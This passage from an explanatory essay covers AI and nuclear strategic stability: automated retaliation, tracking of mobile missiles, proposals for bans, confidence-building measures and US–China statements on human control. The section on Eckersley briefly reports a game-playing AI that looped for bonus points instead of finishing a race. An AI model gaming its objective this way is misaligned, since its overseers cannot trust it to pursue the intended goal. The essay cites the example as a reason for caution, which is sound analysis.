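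Some strategists, however, put other goals ahead of control. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. The Soviet Union seems to have built a similar system, Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military's General Staff, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker.

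Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders, who would not have to fire at the first ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain even after their deaths. Automation might therefore relieve some of the pressure to launch on warning. But it would also add another system that could fail, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which it was supposed to deter.

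### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also make it easier to find the weapons a country relies on to retaliate. Nuclear powers protect some of their missiles by hiding them in submarines or moving them around on trucks. Drones could watch the trucks for long periods, while algorithms combined their pictures with other intelligence almost as it arrived. At sea, sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. A country that thought a rival could find all of its weapons might feel it had to use them before it lost them.

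Horowitz doubts that such tracking would be good enough for a successful first strike. The attacker would have to locate every launcher across a large country, pass the locations to its forces and hit all the launchers before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. Tracking submarines with underwater drones would also be difficult, because the drones are small and have limited power, and radio signals travel poorly through seawater. Watching even a few known passages would take a very large number of sensors, as well as better batteries and smaller electronics.

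He admits that this reply depends on how fast technology advances. As evidence, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that it would take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten. Better software does not make seawater easier to see through, however, so submarines remain physically hard to track. The defender's fear also matters, because a government could begin to doubt that its submarines were safe long before anyone was able to find them.

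### Does confidence make countries more careful?

The arguments on both sides may be right at different times, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Horowitz describes three stages in how people use a new technology. At first they trust it too much, and automation bias is the main danger. After disappointments or accidents they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. With experience, people's expectations eventually match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

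Horowitz thinks AI threatens strategic stability most during the period of overconfidence, when governments might rely on unproven early-warning algorithms or take risks because they believe AI surveillance gives them an advantage. Too little trust is also dangerous, since officials might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. But he acknowledges that a little distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, and that some technologies never go through these stages of distrust and overconfidence.

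The West Point results don't fit this sequence neatly. The same group of cadets followed some bad advice and rejected a great deal of good advice, so overconfidence and distrust can coexist. Nuclear warning adds another problem, because people learn how far to trust most machines by seeing them succeed and fail, but a warning system may run for decades without a real attack. Its operators can learn from experience how often it gives false alarms but not how well it would detect an attack.

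Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, the less willing it will be to take dangerous risks with AI, because it has less to gain. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States, which chose to develop its B-21 nuclear bomber with a crew on board.

Russia is a difficult case for this argument because it has a large nuclear arsenal, yet in 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weak conventional forces, which make it depend more on nuclear ones. But he also argues that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which would explain Poseidon equally well. Unless researchers can measure a country's confidence separately from its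 choices about AI, they could always conclude that a government that took risks felt insecure.

Armed forces have barely begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems, and Horowitz writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about the effect on stability. His prediction is therefore a reasoned guess about how governments will behave. Large language models add to the uncertainty because armed forces are exploring them for a wide range of tasks. *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, warns that these models can make bad decisions and could even trigger a nuclear war.

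## How was the essay received, and what became of its concerns?

The essay drew little recorded response. The political science department at the University of Pennsylvania announced it in two sentences. The Living Library, a website that collects work on innovation in governance, reposted its first three paragraphs without comment, including Horowitz's claim that AI is an enabler rather than a weapon. A limited search of reference lists and course syllabuses found no later work that cites or assigns the essay.

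Readers turned instead to the longer article Horowitz published the following month, *Artificial Intelligence International Competition and the Balance of Power*. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a syllabus for newcomers to the field, listed the article among nine works to read first. Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, recommended it to people attending a September 2018 meeting on AI and nuclear deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Loss's summary mentions the comparison with electricity but gives more space to the two scenarios for how military AI might spread. Readers probably preferred the article because it gave scholars a developed theory to argue with.

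Horowitz's ideas clearly reached students and scholars through his other works, but there is no evidence that they did so through the Bulletin essay. A course on MIT OpenCourseWare opens with his 2020 review of whether emerging military technologies matter for international politics. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 article on the ethics of preparing for war, quotes his and Scharre's warning that brittle machine decisions are a particular problem in a crisis before fighting starts. Later uses of the electricity comparison aren't evidence of the essay's influence either, because the comparison was common by 2018. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the record of a workshop in New York, the political scientist Jennifer Spindel credits it to Scharre.

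### What other analysts feared in 2018

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, Eckersley (2018) started from nearly the same premise as Horowitz but reached a much more cautious conclusion. He was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, two months after Google's decision to leave Project Maven. He argued that AI is a whole category of technologies, as computers were when they first appeared, rather than a type of weapon like a cruise missile. He advised armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work in the near future, and perhaps for longer. In the meantime, they could use it for logistics, for diagnosing and repairing equipment, and for defending computer networks.

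Eckersley's reasons were mostly technical. Researchers had put markings on a turtle that made computer-vision systems mistake it for a rifle, and nobody knew how to prevent such tricks altogether. In another experiment, software that learned a boat-racing game by trial and error drove in loops to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. He also pointed out that weapons often share code, so an enemy who learned to seize one drone might be able to seize all of them. He worried most about encounters between the automated systems of rival armed forces, because their combined behaviour would be too complex to model.

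Eckersley and Horowitz differ over how far to trust armed forces to restrain themselves. Horowitz thought that doubts about safety and reliability could limit how armed forces choose to use AI. Eckersley wanted them to hold back until research had removed those doubts, and argued that this would serve the strategic interests of the major powers. The American armed forces didn't wait, and by 2026 they were using AI to help choose targets in Iran, one of the uses Eckersley most wanted to postpone.

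Lohn and Geist were concerned with nuclear weapons. They noted that Putin, in the speech about AI and ruling the world, had also spoken of "threats that are difficult to predict", and they thought the gravest of these might involve nuclear stability. In a longer paper for RAND, an American research institute, they looked ahead to 2040 and considered AI that tracks an enemy's weapons and AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate. According to Loss, they concluded that AI could worsen the strains on nuclear stability even if technical progress was modest. Horowitz had allowed that slow progress might turn the promise of AI into hype, but Lohn and Geist thought it would not remove the danger, partly because an adversary reacts to what it believes a system can do.

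In the Bulletin series, Lora Saalman described how China's fear of missing a surprise attack might affect its forces. According to Loss, she linked this fear to Chinese work on swarms that could confront nuclear-capable American aircraft and ships, to reported internal discussions of launch on warning, and to research on AI for high-precision weapons. Loss writes that she also warned that such efforts could end in a false alarm.

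Her account complicates Horowitz's view that China wants to use AI to disrupt American superiority. A swarm China built out of fear might look exactly like one it built to gain an advantage, and the United States would have to respond without knowing which it was.

### Should governments ban particular uses?

Peter Asaro, whose essay closed the Bulletin series, called for prompt regulation of autonomous weapons. In a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he had argued on moral grounds that a decision to kill requires human judgment and that nobody may hand it to a machine. On this view, better software would not solve the problem, because even a weapon that never hit the wrong target would kill people without anyone having decided that they, in particular, should die.

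There is also a practical case for a ban, because one country's restraint may not last. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article on strategic stability, Johnson quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but would have to reconsider how to compete if a rival was "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". A treaty could relieve that pressure, provided each side could tell whether the other was complying. It would also be easier to agree on before armed forces had reorganised around the weapons.

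Opponents of a ban reply that nobody has defined what it would cover. The American definition is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Critics say this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. The definition also fits the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. Another influential definition counts only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. This excludes most of the weapons that armed forces have, so a government can support a ban on those terms and give up almost nothing.

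Verifying a ban is just as difficult. Inspectors can't tell a self-flying drone from a remotely piloted one by looking, and a government could install the banned software overnight. Opponents of a ban can also argue that some defensive tasks require a faster response than any person could give.

Horowitz's claim that AI is an enabler is a reason not to ban military AI as a whole, which would be like banning electricity from warships, but it doesn't rule out banning a particular use. Chemistry has countless civilian applications, and nearly every government has still agreed to ban chemical weapons. If the consequences of AI depend on the application, as Horowitz says, governments have good reason to consider applications one at a time, and some may deserve a ban.

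Broadly, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose special rules for any military system that needs machine learning to work and that helps select targets or apply force, even if it only advises a person who makes the final decision. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, with or without human supervision, and from giving orders to human soldiers. For other systems, they want shared testing standards, which a voluntary group of governments would keep revising.

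They count Project Maven among the systems their rules would cover. This is an important advantage over a ban on autonomous weapons, which would not have affected Maven's first software and could leave out much of the AI that contributed to the strikes on Iran.

### Measures short of arms control

The Stanley Foundation, the Bulletin's partner in the 2018 series, changed its name to the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and took up the subject again in 2019. Together with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it brought governments, companies and researchers to UN headquarters for two days. Participants feared, much as Horowitz had, that an arms race would lead governments to deploy AI before testing it properly and to hide what they were doing. They also saw benefits beyond weapons, such as better maintenance, less harm to civilians and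 clearer communication during peacekeeping.

One contributor, Wu Jinhuai of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, suggested that automation might even reduce the number of wars. He expected it to make the outcome of a war easier to predict, so countries would not start wars they were likely to lose. But a country that could predict an easy victory might be more willing to attack.

The participants disagreed about whether existing international law was sufficient, but generally agreed that governments would need a combination of approaches, including self-regulation, agreements between states and confidence-building measures. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published a non-binding summary of these views.

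Horowitz focused on confidence-building measures, which are less formal than arms control and are meant to prevent accidental war through steps such as notification or information sharing. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, presented them as a model for managing the risks of military AI because states had used them since the Cold War to strengthen strategic stability. He and Scharre developed the idea in a report that CNAS published in January 2021. They based it on all countries' shared interest in avoiding unintended war, and suggested standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems.

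A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how this might work. It set rules for their warships and military aircraft when they met at sea, including a promise not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Neither navy gave up any ships, but the rules made it easier for a captain to tell a routine encounter from the start of an attack.

Uncrewed ships make that judgment harder. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that an adversary may not know whether a machine's behaviour reflects what any human intended, even when the machine is working properly. A captain would have less reason to treat a strange manoeuvre as a deliberate threat if navies told each other in advance how their uncrewed ships would behave and could quickly report malfunctions.

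Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than a ban because they leave each country's weapons alone, but this is also their main weakness. They do little about a government that wants to take risks or lies about its systems, and they work slowly compared with a crisis at machine speed. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that they were not a panacea. Horowitz still recommended them in 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The idea has also spread beyond his own writing. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on them, cites three works he co-wrote on the subject.

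### What governments have agreed

Horowitz worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, finishing as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. The United States produced two important policies on military AI during that time, but the dates alone don't show that his 2018 essay influenced either.

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and it relies on testing, training and review to achieve this. It does not require a person to control every use of lethal force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that it leaves important terms undefined. For example, it requires a new review after a substantial change to a system, but doesn't define how much a machine-learning model must change for the change to be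 substantial.

The following month the State Department announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and issued a revised version that November. Endorsing states agree that they should review military AI for compliance with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their working lives. They should also train users to guard against automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

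The declaration is not legally binding, bans no weapon and has no way to check whether states comply. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the first version "feeble" in a headline and wanted a treaty instead. Supporters could answer that the declaration covers all military AI, including software that only advises people, and that many governments accepted it within two years. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

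The nuclear powers have dealt with that question separately. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for any nuclear launch, and it later joined Britain and France in urging China and Russia to make similar commitments. When presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this affirmation, and it is the clearest statement the two countries have made together on the subject. But it is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not define human control. It also does not restrict AI in early warning or in advice to leaders, so a president could order a launch because of an algorithm's false alarm without violating it.

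In September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is a traditional confidence-building measure, and its value will depend on whether officials use it during an emergency.

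Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November, and their governments described the result differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

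The Biden–Xi statement concerns only nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but neither country has committed to it in writing. Human involvement is also a weaker condition than human control. The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were involved in the decision to fire, and so is an officer who approves a long list of targets without time to examine each one.
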